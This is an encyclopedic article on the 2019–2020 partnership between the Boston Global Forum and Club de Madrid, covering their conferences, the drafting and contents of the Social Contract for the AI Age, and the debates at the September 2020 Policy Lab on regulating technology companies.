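# The Boston Global Forum and Club de Madrid partnership on transatlantic digital governance

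## The two organisations and the question they took up, 2018 to early 2020

The Boston Global Forum (BGF) is a think tank in Boston, Massachusetts. Club de Madrid is an association of democratic former presidents and prime ministers, based in Madrid. In 2019 and 2020 the two worked together on how Europe and North America should govern digital technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Their main joint event was an online conference in September 2020, where they backed a document called the Social Contract for the AI Age. Most of the record of the partnership comes from the partners themselves.

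### The partners and their vocabulary

Club de Madrid grew out of a conference on transitions to democracy that brought serving and former leaders to Madrid in October 2001. The former leaders among them decided to set up a lasting organisation to carry the conference's initiatives through. In law it is a Spanish association, and under the charter that Club de Madrid (2024) adopted, new full members must be democratically elected former heads of state or government. Existing members vote on each candidate, and they may not consider anyone who is facing prosecution. A brochure from Club de Madrid (2026) counts 132 members from 74 countries, Bill Clinton, Gordon Brown and Michelle Bachelet among them. (The full legal name is World Leadership Alliance–Club de Madrid, hence the abbreviation WLA-CdM in documents of 2019 and 2020.)

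Such a body has access to governments. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, became the Club's president in January 2026, as Club de Madrid (2026) announced. That September the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, received her at the Moncloa, the seat of his government, and endorsed the Club's priorities, according to a government release, *Pedro Sánchez destaca la labor del Club de Madrid* (2026). But access guarantees no more than a meeting. The charter allows the Club to advise a state on its transition to democracy only if that state asks.

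BGF's standing is more academic. According to its offshoot, the Michael Dukakis Institute, four people founded it in 2012: Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts; the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson and John Quelch; and Nguyen Anh Tuan, its chief executive. It holds conferences, gives awards and publishes proposals, many of them under a programme called AI World Society (AIWS), which Dukakis traces to a meeting at his home in 2017. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking* (Weldon, 2025) quotes Nguyen on partnerships with "G7 nations" and the United Nations, but the profile relies almost entirely on BGF's own people, so it is weak evidence of influence. Neither organisation can pass laws, sign treaties or compel governments to act.

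The partners framed their project as a new social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement among the members of a society on the powers and duties they accept for mutual benefit. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the idea to explain why people might owe obedience to a government. The contract is usually hypothetical, a way of asking what terms people would have reason to accept. BGF and Club de Madrid used the phrase more loosely, for an agreement among governments, companies, citizens and others over the use of AI, which they planned to put in writing.

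The partners' documents often use the terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" when discussing who should negotiate such a settlement. In multilateral governance, governments act together, usually through an international organisation such as the UN. In multistakeholder governance, companies, experts and civil society groups help make the rules alongside governments.

### Vīķe-Freiberga and the first contacts

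Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, president of Latvia from 1999 to 2007, belonged to both organisations. She had been president of Club de Madrid since 2014, and she sat on BGF's Board of Thinkers and on a committee for AIWS standards and practice, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's profile *Vaira Vike-Freiberga*. Dukakis later recalled that many of his colleagues in Boston first met her when she was a senior fellow at Harvard's Institute of Politics.

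The contacts of 2018 were mostly ceremonial. On 28 January Nguyen presented Vaira Vike-Freiberga with a Certificate of Honor, as the Michael Dukakis Institute reported in *Two Boston Organizations Honor Former Latvian President Vaira Vike Freiberga*. On 25 April she spoke at a BGF conference on the G7 at the Harvard Faculty Club, and BGF posted a video of it. Three weeks later BGF made her its Distinguished Innovation Leader, according to its *Vaira Vike-Freiberga*.

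In *Discussing Democracy in a Digital World*, a Michael Dukakis Institute post from around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, BGF's staff also wrote that they were "working closely" with Club de Madrid on its Next Generation Democracy initiative, a series of discussions about the state of democracy. They were interested in using AI to detect and remove fake news, but named no joint product. Club de Madrid's *Policy Lab*, its page about the 2020 conference, called the collaboration "long-lasting", though the dated contacts then went back less than three years.

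On 21 October 2019, as Vīķe-Freiberga's presidency was ending, BGF named her World Leader for Peace and Security, the highest honour it gave her. It did so at a dinner in Madrid during the Club's annual conference, where Dukakis spoke by video and Chinchilla, then a vice-president of the Club, was master of ceremonies. Nguyen and Alex Pentland, a data scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were also on the programme.

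BGF published two differing accounts of her acceptance speech. In its news report, Boston Global Forum's *President Vaira-Vike Freiberga, recipient of the 2019 World Leader for Peace* (2019), she thanks BGF for giving her this title for a second consecutive year, though her 2018 title was in fact a different one, and calls for more research on how AI affects society and democracy. In the transcript, published in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2019* (2019), she says she has had the honour "twice in a row" because the guests have heard the "ill Adagio" twice. The transcriber presumably misheard *laudatio*, the speech of praise, and she was joking about the length of the evening. In the transcript she asks for basic science of every kind, free of commercial orders. Her example is Michael Faraday, who could not have told the politician William Gladstone what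 electricity would be good for.

### The Policy Dialogue of October 2019

That dinner took place during Club de Madrid's annual Policy Dialogue, a conference on how AI would affect democracy, held on 21 and 22 October in Madrid's city hall. The host partner was the IE School of Global and Public Affairs, part of a private university in the city. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, was the main donor, and its chairman had a place on the opening panel. BGF's part was the dinner, which Club de Madrid's programme, *Digital Transformation and The Future of Democracy* (2019), described as "offered by" BGF. BGF wrote that it had "co-organized" the dinner and claimed no role in the Dialogue itself.

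Three working groups had spent the preceding months drafting recommendations. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy, led the group on fundamental rights. George Tilesch of the polling company Ipsos led another on trust and public debate in an age of disinformation. Maciej Kuziemski and Manuel Muñiz of IE led the third, on "Data Economies and the Future of the Social Contract" (announcement by the host, IE Center for the Governance of Change, *Policy Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*). In Madrid each group held two sessions with outside experts and former leaders, the first on diagnosis and the second on policy responses. The group leaders then reported to a closing plenary on a "Call for Action".

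The Club's members then issued a joint statement, *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy*. They committed themselves to "promote a democratic approach to digital transformation", AI in particular, and to press leaders in office to regulate early instead of reacting to each new technology. They worried about the mass collection of personal data, rising inequality, manipulated information, and technology companies that curate public debate without democratic accountability. They also expected benefits, such as better public services and citizens better able to hold governments to account. The statement itself proposes no specific law or deadline, but the members promised detailed recommendations over the following months.

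In this statement the Club already wrote that inequality and changes in employment called for "a redefinition of the social contract". In October 2019 the Club used that phrase in connection with IE's working group and the economics of data and jobs. BGF used the term "social contract" differently, in a text it called the AIWS Social Contract 2020, which emphasised a balance of power among institutions. The joint project of 2020 adopted BGF's version.

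### The problem in the concept note

Club de Madrid's concept note for the project, *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance*, is the clearest statement of what the partners wanted to find out. It starts from the growing dependence of telecommunications, medical devices and financial services on systems that a small number of large companies develop and operate. In the Club's view, the complexity of the technology and the concentration of the markets together give those companies "unprecedented leverage" over the public policy meant to govern them.

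One response was to give the companies a part in making policy. Supporters of democracy had long accepted that governments should consult widely before they make policy. In June 2019 a panel on digital cooperation appointed by the UN Secretary-General went further and recommended a multistakeholder approach, arguing that governments could not manage international digital cooperation alone. The Club pointed out that this approach was not new. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, has set technical standards for internet protocols since 1986. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation, has managed the global system of domain names since 1998. Public bodies had also set up permanent multistakeholder advisory groups, such as the one attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

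The Club objected to multistakeholder bodies on democratic grounds. Voters choose a government and can remove it, and other institutions check its power between elections. Most participants in a multistakeholder body have private interests and are not accountable to the wider public. Such a body also includes only a few of the many people with a stake in an issue, so it may be less inclusive than an ordinary government consultation, even though it was created to be inclusive.

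The Club's one counterargument was that policy-makers could not avoid dealing with the companies. Their money, technical knowledge and capacity to innovate give them leverage over public authorities, and also put them in the best position to build technical remedies for the problems that technology causes. Governments and international organisations therefore had to redesign policy-making to "constructively engage" the companies "while protecting the democratic mandate of public policy-makers". The Club asked whether multistakeholder governance was "the lesser of all evils", or whether another form of inclusive policy-making would serve the public better. It also asked whether the spread of multistakeholder bodies was a symptom of a weakening multilateral system or could make that system stronger.

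The note treats both sides of this question fairly, but the argument from necessity shows only that rule-makers need knowledge and cooperation from companies, which a parliament can get by summoning witnesses or requiring disclosure. The Club also needed to show that companies should share in the decision, which is where the concern about the democratic mandate arises. The IETF and ICANN are of limited help as precedents because everyone who runs a network gains from a common protocol, so private and public interests mostly coincide, whereas a limit on what a company may do with personal data costs it money. The note's stated objectives also prejudge its questions by treating technology companies as "key stakeholders" and aiming to harmonise the multilateral and multistakeholder approaches. In one passage the Club also listed "AI assistants" as stakeholders, next to citizens, without explaining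 how software could hold a stake.

The Club chose to compare Europe with North America because it considered digital policy-making "most dynamic" in those two regions and expected a contrast between them to yield the best practices and the newest ideas. It gave no example of a law or policy from either side, and it did not explain why practices from two rich regions should suit the global system it hoped to strengthen. A press note for the meeting, also called *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance*, gives a more political reason. The organisers wrote that transatlantic cooperation was "currently at a low time" and that finding new areas of agreement was imperative. They hoped the meeting would lead to a transatlantic alliance for digital governance.

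### The meeting that did not take place

The partners planned to take up these questions in Boston in April 2020, after some weeks of preparatory discussion online. According to the concept note, the first day would be a roundtable of about 30 people, with 15 Club members and 15 technology experts from government, universities, civil society and companies. A half-day of open plenary sessions would follow. A second meeting, in Europe, had no date yet, and the final report would come after it. The Club's objections to multistakeholder bodies could also have been raised against this invited group, half of whom were former leaders who no longer answered to any electorate. But the stakes were much lower because the group would only make recommendations.

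In its press note, Club de Madrid reported around 50 participants at the roundtable, with the first day at Harvard and the second at MIT. Both of the Club's documents give the dates as 28 and 29 April, but Boston Global Forum's event page, *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance*, gives 27 to 29 April. The Club's dates fit the day and a half of sessions in the concept note, and BGF did not say what the extra day was for. A Vietnamese company, ATC Tram Huong Khanh Hoa, sponsored the roundtable.

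COVID-19 led the organisers to move the Boston meeting to 16–18 September and schedule an online discussion to start on 28 April, as they announced in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Aiws.Net Hosts the Policy Discussion on Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020). The pandemic had given governments a reason to track people's movements and had helped false claims about the virus to spread, so the organisers also added global health security to the programme, along with a proposal to monitor how governments and companies use AI. In late July, they announced in the Boston Global Forum's *WLA-CdM and BGF will co-organize a Virtual Conference in September 2020* (2020) that the whole event would take place online on the same September dates.

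## How the Social Contract for the AI Age was drafted and what it says

While the organisers postponed their conference from April to September 2020, a small group around BGF wrote the text that the conference would take up. Nguyen and Pentland had presented the plan in Madrid in October 2019. Seven people signed version 1.0 on 5 May 2020, and ten signed the final text, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), on 9 September.

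### From a talk to a text

BGF first discussed the idea at a Harvard conference on 23 September 2019, and Nguyen took it to the Riga Conference on 12 October, according to Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Social Contract 2020 contributes principles to shape a more peaceful, secure*. Nguyen and Pentland's *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security* (2019) is the script of the Madrid talk of 21 October. It opens by congratulating Vīķe-Freiberga on her award, so they presumably gave the talk at the dinner in her honour.

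Nguyen and Pentland asked what rules a rational person would accept without knowing whether they would hold power or be subject to it. They called this a central question of any social contract, though the formulation comes from the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls, who used it as a test of fairness. They credited earlier social contracts with leading to the rule of law and divided government, and later to public schooling and unemployment insurance. They wanted an update because digital technology could strengthen either citizens or the people who control them. As examples of the danger, they cited facial recognition in China and Facebook and Google's use of personal data to influence what people buy.

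The plan set out five centres of power (government, citizens, firms, civil society organisations and AI assistants), each meant to check the others. The United States would have seven, because its government has three branches. BGF and MIT Connection Science, the research group that Pentland directed, would draft the contract during 2020. Club de Madrid had no role in the plan beyond a general invitation to the audience to send ideas.

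Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at MIT and a BGF board member, then wrote a draft dated 21 January 2020. Both later versions take much of their wording from it, including the passages on national AI strategies. Two of her proposals were later dropped: a precautionary principle for new applications of AI, and a universal digital currency under international management. She had also written that AI "enhanced (?)" everyone's basic rights and dignity, with a question mark that was removed by May.

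Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues (2020) set out version 1.0 in *Framework for Social Contract 2020*. Their five co-authors were Nguyen, Pentland, Thomas Patterson, the Harvard psychiatrist David Silbersweig, and Nghia Trong Pham, an official at the office of Vietnam's National Assembly. None of the seven belonged to Club de Madrid. The final text omits Pham's name and adds four others. Vīķe-Freiberga and Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, were Club members. The other two were Vint Cerf of Google, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer. Rotenberg had joined the Michael Dukakis Institute that summer and launched the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) there with Nguyen.

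| | Madrid talk, October 2019 | Version 1.0, May 2020 | Final text, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Two speakers | Seven authors | Ten signatories |
| Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance | Absent | Eight founding countries | No countries named |
| Whose conduct to monitor | Governments, firms, AI systems | Governments, companies, individuals | Governments, companies, individuals |
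| Exchange of good deeds for money or goods | Absent | Present | Present |
| Control of data | Individuals, helped by collective action | Individuals, alone or collectively | Individuals and communities, with data cooperatives |
| AIWS City | Absent | Absent | Present |

### What the Contract asks of each party

The signatories compare the Contract to TCP/IP, the two protocols on which the internet runs. The Internet Protocol gives each machine an address and carries data between machines in small packets. The Transmission Control Protocol checks that the packets have arrived and puts them in order. Computers from rival manufacturers can exchange data because they all follow these rules. The Contract would likewise be a "platform for connection among governments, stakeholders, and private and public institutions".

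The comparison with TCP/IP works as a description of shared standards, but it hides the main difficulty, which is enforcement. A machine that departs from TCP/IP cannot communicate, so nobody has to enforce the protocol, but a government that spies on its citizens can still trade and negotiate with everyone else. TCP/IP also works the same way whatever the packets contain, whereas the Contract is mostly about how people and institutions should behave.

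It rests on six principles:

1. AI must respect fundamental human rights, including dignity, the rule of law and privacy.
2. People should judge AI systems from the standpoint of the individual and of society as a whole.
3. The Contract should serve sustainable, inclusive development and a "people-centered economy".
4. It should be transparent and accountable, with policies based on trustworthy data.
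5. Communities must have control over their data.
6. Society needs data literacy at every level, and open, trustworthy information.

Version 1.0 had only four principles, and the last three of these six are new. For the data in the fourth principle, the signatories point to the indicators of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the World Economic Forum's environmental, social and governance metrics. The likely source is Pentland, who argued that year in an article for the UN that capitalism should be measured by more than money, and recommended the UN indicators because every nation had agreed to them (Pentland, 2020).

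The duties of the five power centres take up most of the document. Citizens have a right to privacy, control over their own data, free expression online and access to any website "without restriction". They are also entitled to be educated about AI and to take part in politics. In return they must pay taxes, supply some personal information (the document's example is a census), and refrain from hacking, disinformation and online hate.

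The Social Contract for the AI Age gives governments the most duties. They must keep their own use of AI open to audit, pass laws to ensure AI benefits society, provide a safety net, and protect intellectual property without closing off common knowledge. They must also enable communities to take control of their data. Companies must permit independent audits, accept common rules on data ownership with penalties for breaking them, and use AI to share wealth. Civil society organisations monitor governments and companies, help make the rules, and enable data cooperatives.

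In a data cooperative, people voluntarily pool their personal data for the benefit of the group. One user who withholds data from a large company has almost no effect on it, but a few hundred thousand acting together can bargain over terms. Pentland compared the arrangement to the labour unions of the early 1900s. The script of the Madrid talk had already linked to a paper on data cooperatives, so the idea predates its inclusion in the Contract. In his slides, *Social Contract 2020*, Pentland (2019) also sketched a way to "share answers not data", with a log of everything for auditors. An outside party sends a question to the place where the data sits and gets back only the result. The Contract gives control of data both to each individual and to each community, and a member may well object to what the community wants to do, but the Contract has no rule for such conflicts.

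"Supply Chain 2020" is the closest the Contract comes to an economic sanction. Companies would receive incentives to trade only with firms and countries that accept the Contract and endorse Supply Chain 2020. The term seems to describe a trading bloc whose members favour one another, but the Contract does not define it or specify who would provide the incentives. No country had signed the Contract, so none yet qualified as a trading partner under this rule.

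AI assistants are the most unusual of the five parties. In Madrid, Nguyen and Pentland had called them "a source of power in their own right" and wanted them regulated, with some assistants designed to monitor and control the use of AI. In the final text they are "an interface to facilitate compliance with established standards". They should support their users and engage in "mutual support and supervision" with the other power centres, under the control of communities of users. They have no rights of their own, and it is hard to see how they could balance the other four powers. An assistant adds to the power of whoever controls it, whether that is the users it obeys or the manufacturer that can retrain it, and the signatories did not require manufacturers to hand over control.

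The document ends with six implementation measures, none of which has a timetable or budget. The signatories wanted a code of ethics for developers and users of AI, and a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals. They wanted the UN, governments, companies and civil society to recognise the Contract, and they wanted a UN convention on AI to bind governments to common rules. The Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would be "the global authority to enforce" the Contract. The last measure, added in September, was AIWS City, an "all-digital virtual city" based on the Contract's standards.

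### Who would enforce it

Choucri and colleagues had proposed that the Alliance's first members include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan. That is the G7 without Italy, plus India and Australia. Boston Global Forum (2020) then announced a roundtable on the Alliance for 1 July, together with Club de Madrid. The expected participants included the co-chairs of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China. By September the list of countries had been dropped. The drafters may have decided against naming eight governments that had not agreed to join, or they may have wanted a text that other countries could sign, but this is guesswork. The Contract gives no indication of which countries would belong or how they would be admitted.

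In September 2020, nobody could enforce the Contract. Its ten signatories were private individuals, not government representatives. The Alliance was supposed to hold governments to the Contract, but governments would first have to create the Alliance. In December 2020, Dukakis still called it "forthcoming" in his foreword to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020).

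The Alliance's members could consent to its authority, but their consent would not give it authority over other countries, and the signatories wanted a global authority. The proposed UN convention could cover more countries. But the UN includes many governments that a democratic alliance would exclude, and the signatories did not explain how the convention and the Alliance would work together.

The Contract can be read more generously as a statement of aims. In a letter sent the week after the Policy Lab, *Governor Michael Dukakis and President Vaira Vike-Freiberga invite thinkers, leaders, and innovators*, the two lead signatories called it a "global declaration" and said their next step was to build public support. Declarations can matter even if no one enforces them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was also not binding, and it shaped many later treaties, but it began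 with the votes of 48 governments. BGF later moved towards reading the Contract this way. Nguyen (2021), reprinting it in *Remaking the World*, changed most of the government duties from statements ("all governments implement") to recommendations ("all governments should implement").

### Monitoring citizens

Version 1.0 introduced two ideas about the conduct of ordinary people, and the final text kept both. The first was that the monitoring system would evaluate individuals, as well as governments and companies, on their contribution to upholding norms, "common values" and international laws. In the Madrid talk and Choucri's January draft, civil society organisations had monitored only governments and companies. The second idea was to reward good deeds. Choucri had already asked governments to create incentives for citizens to use AI in ways that benefit society. Version 1.0 added the example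 that a person's good work "will be recognized as value", which they could exchange for money, products or services.

Nguyen described a version of this exchange at the Policy Lab a week after the signing. According to Club de Madrid's final report, AIWS City would have a system called "AIWS Value", which would count social contributions alongside products and services, and an exchangeable blockchain currency called "AIWS Reward".

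In the same foreword of December 2020, Dukakis wrote about China's "social scoring system", which he said gave people numeric scores "based on their allegiance to the government". This description was too simple, because China had a mix of blacklists and local pilot schemes, with no single national score for each citizen. He cited with evident approval a call from civil society groups and experts to ban such practices. Yet three months earlier he had signed a document that called for a system to evaluate individuals and suggested that governments make good deeds exchangeable for goods.

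The Contract's evaluation system differs from the Chinese one that Dukakis criticized. Its standard is honesty, accountability and respect for law, whereas his complaint about China concerned loyalty to the government. The Contract does not mention numeric scores or attach any loss of services to a poor evaluation, and its system would also monitor governments and companies. It includes safeguards for privacy, free expression, "unimpeded political participation", and access to due process, a fair trial and a remedy for injustice. The due process clause was added in September, so the final text protects people better than version 1.0 did.

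These safeguards have gaps in the areas that a monitoring system would affect most. The Contract gives citizens the right to withhold their data from businesses but not from the state. It guarantees free expression and prohibits disinformation without naming anyone to decide which is which. It also does not specify who would run the monitoring system, what the system could record or what officials could do with the results. Under the test that Nguyen and Pentland had proposed in Madrid, a person who might end up on either side of such a system would want all of that settled before agreeing to it. The rights that the Contract does grant would also depend on enforcement, which it lacks. The simplest fix would have been to delete the word "individuals" and return to monitoring the powerful, as the Madrid talk had proposed.

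### What Club de Madrid contributed

The partners' accounts disagree on who produced the Contract and when. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Social Contract for the AI Age, completed and officially launched on* (2020) dates the launch to 9 September and calls the ten signatories "co-authors". MIT's repository entry for Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues (2020), *Social Contract for the AI Age*, also lists all ten as authors and gives 9 September as the date of issue. But Boston Global Forum's *The Social Contract for the Age AI was officially launched at the* (2020) dates the launch to 16 September, when Patterson presented the document on the first day of the Policy Lab. The text was finished on the 9th and presented publicly on the 16th.

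Five years later, Boston Global Forum's *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age (2019–2020)* (2025) gave a different account, in which Club de Madrid and BGF "jointly called" for a new social contract in 2019 and the Contract resulted from the dialogues that followed, including the Policy Lab. The dates rule out the Lab as a source of the text. The joint call is also doubtful, because the Club's 2019 statement on redefining the social contract did not mention BGF's project, and Nguyen and Pentland had presented that project as the work of BGF and MIT.

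The partners had originally planned the sequence that BGF later described. In the concept note for the meeting planned for April, Club de Madrid called the social contract BGF's initiative and expected the meeting's conclusions to "serve as inputs to strengthen" it. The pandemic then delayed the meeting by five months, until after the text was finished. In its final report, Club de Madrid still wrote that participants had "distilled the key points that the proposed document must have". If so, they had little effect on the wording, since the 2021 reprint has the same principles and six implementation measures as the text of 9 September.

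The Club's documented role is smaller. Two of its members signed, and it co-organised a roundtable with BGF on 12 May, a week after version 1.0 came out, where Choucri presented the text. The speakers included the Club's president, Danilo Türk, its secretary general, María Elena Agüero, and the former Finnish prime minister Esko Aho, according to AI World Society's *Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum co-organized AIWS Roundtable to discuss* (2020). Lagumdžija may have been involved earlier, since Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Social Contract 2020 is introduced and discussed at the World Leadership* (2019) reports that he discussed the idea in Madrid.

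Club members therefore had the opportunity to influence the final version, and the two who signed may have suggested changes. But none of these accounts links a particular change to either of them or to a roundtable discussion. Pentland is a likelier source for the addition of data cooperatives, which were his subject, and Rotenberg, who had spent decades on privacy law, is a likelier source for the stronger language on rights. This is an inference from their other work, and former heads of government could just as naturally have asked for due process.

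Accounts of who produced the text varied. In their September letter, Dukakis and Vīķe-Freiberga called it the result of several years of collaboration between the two organisations. In December, Dukakis thanked Nguyen for having "prepared" it and thanked his friends at Club de Madrid for their collaboration. That same month, the Club referred to the Contract as BGF's work in its final report but as a joint proposal in its press release. When Nguyen reprinted the Contract in 2021, he listed Boston Global Forum as the author and introduced all ten signatories, including Vīķe-Freiberga and Lagumdžija, as BGF's people.

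## The Policy Lab of September 2020

"Policy Lab" is Club de Madrid's name for a working conference meant to produce policy recommendations. The partners prepared for the September 2020 lab with two online roundtables, the first on privacy during the pandemic and the second on elections.

### The roundtables

In the spring of 2020 several countries were using phone apps to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. Club de Madrid's *Live Session*, the announcement of the roundtable on 12 May, asked whether people would have to choose between health and privacy or could have both. Türk, who led the Club and had earlier been president of Slovenia, and Aho discussed this with Choucri, Pentland and Patterson.

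In March, Pentland (2020) had already called the choice between effective and private contact tracing a "false dichotomy" in *Privacy and Security While Responding to COVID-19*, and welcomed designs that protected privacy. In the best-known designs of this kind, phones that come close to each other exchange random codes, and each phone checks for itself whether it has received an infected person's code, so no authority needs a central list of who met whom. The extracts from Choucri's talk on the Contract in Boston Global Forum's *The Social Contract 2020 is TCP/IP for political and social connection* (2020) do not mention tracing apps.

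BGF wanted the second roundtable to "collect ideas" for version 1.0 of the Contract, according to its *WLA-CdM and BGF co-organize the Online AIWS Roundtable* (2020). The session, a discussion of online voting, began on 5 August, but technical problems stopped it after 35 minutes and it resumed on 13 August, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Live Session* (2020). The speakers were Joyce Banda, a former president of Malawi; Hanna Suchocka, a former prime minister of Poland; Alan Doss of the Kofi Annan Foundation; Patterson; and Rotenberg.

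Rotenberg favored paper ballots scanned by machine at the polling place. He wanted elections to be easy to take part in, accurately counted and secret, and he doubted that online voting could meet all three requirements. For people who could not vote in person, he preferred postal voting to online voting because postal failures tend to be local and easy to detect, whereas a failure in an online system can spread widely unnoticed. Boston Global Forum's *Digital Technologies, Elections, and Democracy in times of COVID-19* (2020) includes his main points.

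The organisers asked Patterson why voting had been slower than banking to go digital, according to Boston Global Forum's *Professor Thomas Patterson speaks at the World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid event* (2020). Rotenberg's point about secrecy suggests an answer. Bank customers can check every payment afterwards, but a system that let voters check their votes the same way could also reveal those votes to someone else. The organisers asked Suchocka whether electronic voting would bring in groups that seldom vote or whether their absence had deeper roots in political culture. Boston Global Forum published this question but not her answer.

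The Contract that the signatories finished a month later guarantees "unimpeded political participation" but does not cover how people should cast their votes, so it includes none of the ideas BGF may have collected on that subject.

### Sponsor and speakers

Tram Huong Khanh Hoa, the Vietnamese company that had agreed to support the Boston meeting, also sponsored the online Lab. The company's name refers to agarwood, an aromatic wood for which Khanh Hoa province is famous, as Báo Bắc Ninh's *Led by the nose* (2019) explains. In a recorded video shown during the opening session, the company's chairman, Nguyen Van Tuong, described plans for an "innovation village" in the city of Nha Trang. Neither the press note nor the final report gives the amount the company contributed.

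In July, Boston Global Forum announced that 20 former presidents and prime ministers would take part. By 10 September, Club de Madrid was giving the number as "over 10" in its press note. The programme in the final report lists eight and identifies only seven of them as members of the Club. Others may have watched without speaking. In its release on the final report, Club de Madrid again gave the number as "over 10", described all of these former leaders as members, and named the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov as a participant, though the report does not mention him. The Club seems to have reused the September press note, since the release still contains the phrase "will convened".

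### What to do about the companies

Most speakers agreed that technology was changing faster than governments could regulate it. Jerry Jones, an executive at the data company LiveRamp and an adviser to the Club, warned that democratic institutions that failed to keep up would lose legitimacy, and that very large companies might then set their own rules. Valdis Birkavs, a former prime minister of Latvia, feared that without transatlantic regulation, AI might understand people better than they understood themselves. Aho thought that nobody could stop the technology, but that a society could design a model that created trust and ensured equality. Vīķe-Freiberga saw some benefit in quicker feedback between citizens and governments. She added that humans, "not machines", had to govern, and that governments still had to deliver basic goods.

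The speakers differed more over remedies. Manuel Muñiz, who had co-led a working group at the Club's 2019 conference, was by then a secretary of state in the Spanish foreign ministry. In his keynote he linked digital technology to the concentration of wealth and warned that populism threatened rights on both sides of the Atlantic. He wanted governments to retrain workers, challenge monopolistic practices and tax technology companies that operate across borders. He was using "social contract" in the economic sense, as the Club had in 2019. Patterson followed with BGF's version, in which a new contract would define the rights of individuals, companies and governments and set limits on each.

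Muñiz's proposals to tax technology companies and break up monopolies were among the most concrete at the Lab, but the Club did not add either to its conclusions. The Contract, which was already finished, requires citizens to pay taxes but does not mention either proposal.

On the last day, participants debated who should write the rules. Žaneta Ozoliņa, who chaired the Latvian Transatlantic Organisation, thought a social contract would need special codes of conduct for the private sector. Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, wanted laws, because they establish what the majority wants. He pointed out that Google and Facebook earn advertising money by collecting data on what people read, and that they could remain very successful under good regulation. He thought the main job of a multistakeholder meeting was to work out how to enforce the law.

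Jones, on the same panel, saw a larger role for such meetings. He argued that the press used to expose abuses, but that its business model had failed and technology companies had taken over its role. He concluded that multistakeholder groups should support and "even lead the institutions of democracy" in this field. The Club had warned against something close to this in its concept note. Jan Peter Balkenende, a former prime minister of the Netherlands, closed the session by calling for an approach that was both multilateral and multistakeholder, which did not resolve the disagreement.

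Club de Madrid nevertheless wrote afterwards that the partners had "identified ways of engaging technological companies" while protecting the democratic mandate. The final report contains no such method and does not specify whom governments should consult, what companies should have to disclose or who should decide. Nemitz came closest to an answer. In his view, elected legislatures would make the law, and companies and others would contribute what they know about applying it, so the decision would stay with people whom voters can remove. The Club reported this view but did not adopt it.

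The Lab was also a poor test of how companies behave when they help to make policy. Only two listed speakers, Jones and Vint Cerf of Google, came from established technology companies. Jones advised the Club, and Cerf, who had just signed the Contract, told the Lab that governments had to find a way to reduce abusive uses of technology. Nobody on the programme represented Facebook, Amazon, Apple or Microsoft, or spoke for a company that opposed regulation.

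### A UN treaty and its alternatives

Choucri, who moderated the session on the Contract, told the Lab that it was time for a UN convention on AI, a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it. She also wanted mechanisms to ensure that people could understand the "hidden" features of AI systems. Yu Ping Chan, a UN official, said that the UN had come late to digital cooperation and that 3.6 billion people still had no internet access.

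Nemitz called global enforcement through the UN "a noble hope". He thought people should work for it but saw very few examples in history. A treaty is still possible if he is right, since states can agree on common definitions and duties even if no international body can compel them to comply, and national courts can sometimes apply what was agreed. But his objection is a serious one for the convention that the signatories of the Contract wanted, which would "obligate" governments. He was no more hopeful in December 2021, when he described the agreement needed for international cooperation as "ever less forthcoming" (Nemitz, 2021, *Paul Nemitz speaking at the Boston Global Forum*).

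Nam Pham, an assistant secretary in the Massachusetts state government, said the Contract had to be enforceable even "for places and people who do not share our values". A treaty cannot achieve this, because a government that rejects its values can decline to sign it. Pham called for more creative mechanisms and suggested that AI could help build platforms where people at risk could make themselves heard. Such a platform might influence a government that has to win elections, but it would have much less effect on the governments he seemed to have in mind, which can block it.

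Other international organisations were already working on rules for AI. Andrew Wyckoff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, presented its AI principles, which all 37 members had adopted. The principles cover inclusive growth, human values and fairness, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. They are not legally binding, and Wyckoff said that governments would have to work actively to put them into practice.

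Peggy Valcke, vice-chair of a Council of Europe committee on AI, described a route that could lead to binding law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 47 states, separate from the European Union. Her committee had considered an additional protocol on AI and human rights, which would add obligations to an existing treaty. If the states attached it to the European Convention on Human Rights, people could take violations to the court in Strasbourg. In September 2020 the committee had no text yet. Regine Grienberger of the German foreign ministry spoke about a third effort, the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, which announced plans for EU rules.

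These efforts covered fewer countries than the Contract was meant to, but they were more practical because governments were carrying them out through existing institutions. Lagumdžija, the former Bosnian prime minister who had signed the Contract, seems to have accepted part of this point. He closed the session by asking governments and other parties to expand on "these foundations" at the global level.

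Türk also favoured regional cooperation on the pandemic, at least as a start. He thought coordinating national health systems was the key to dealing with this pandemic and later ones. The EU had managed this fairly well after early delays, while global institutions still needed capable leaders to take the next steps.

### Europe and the United States

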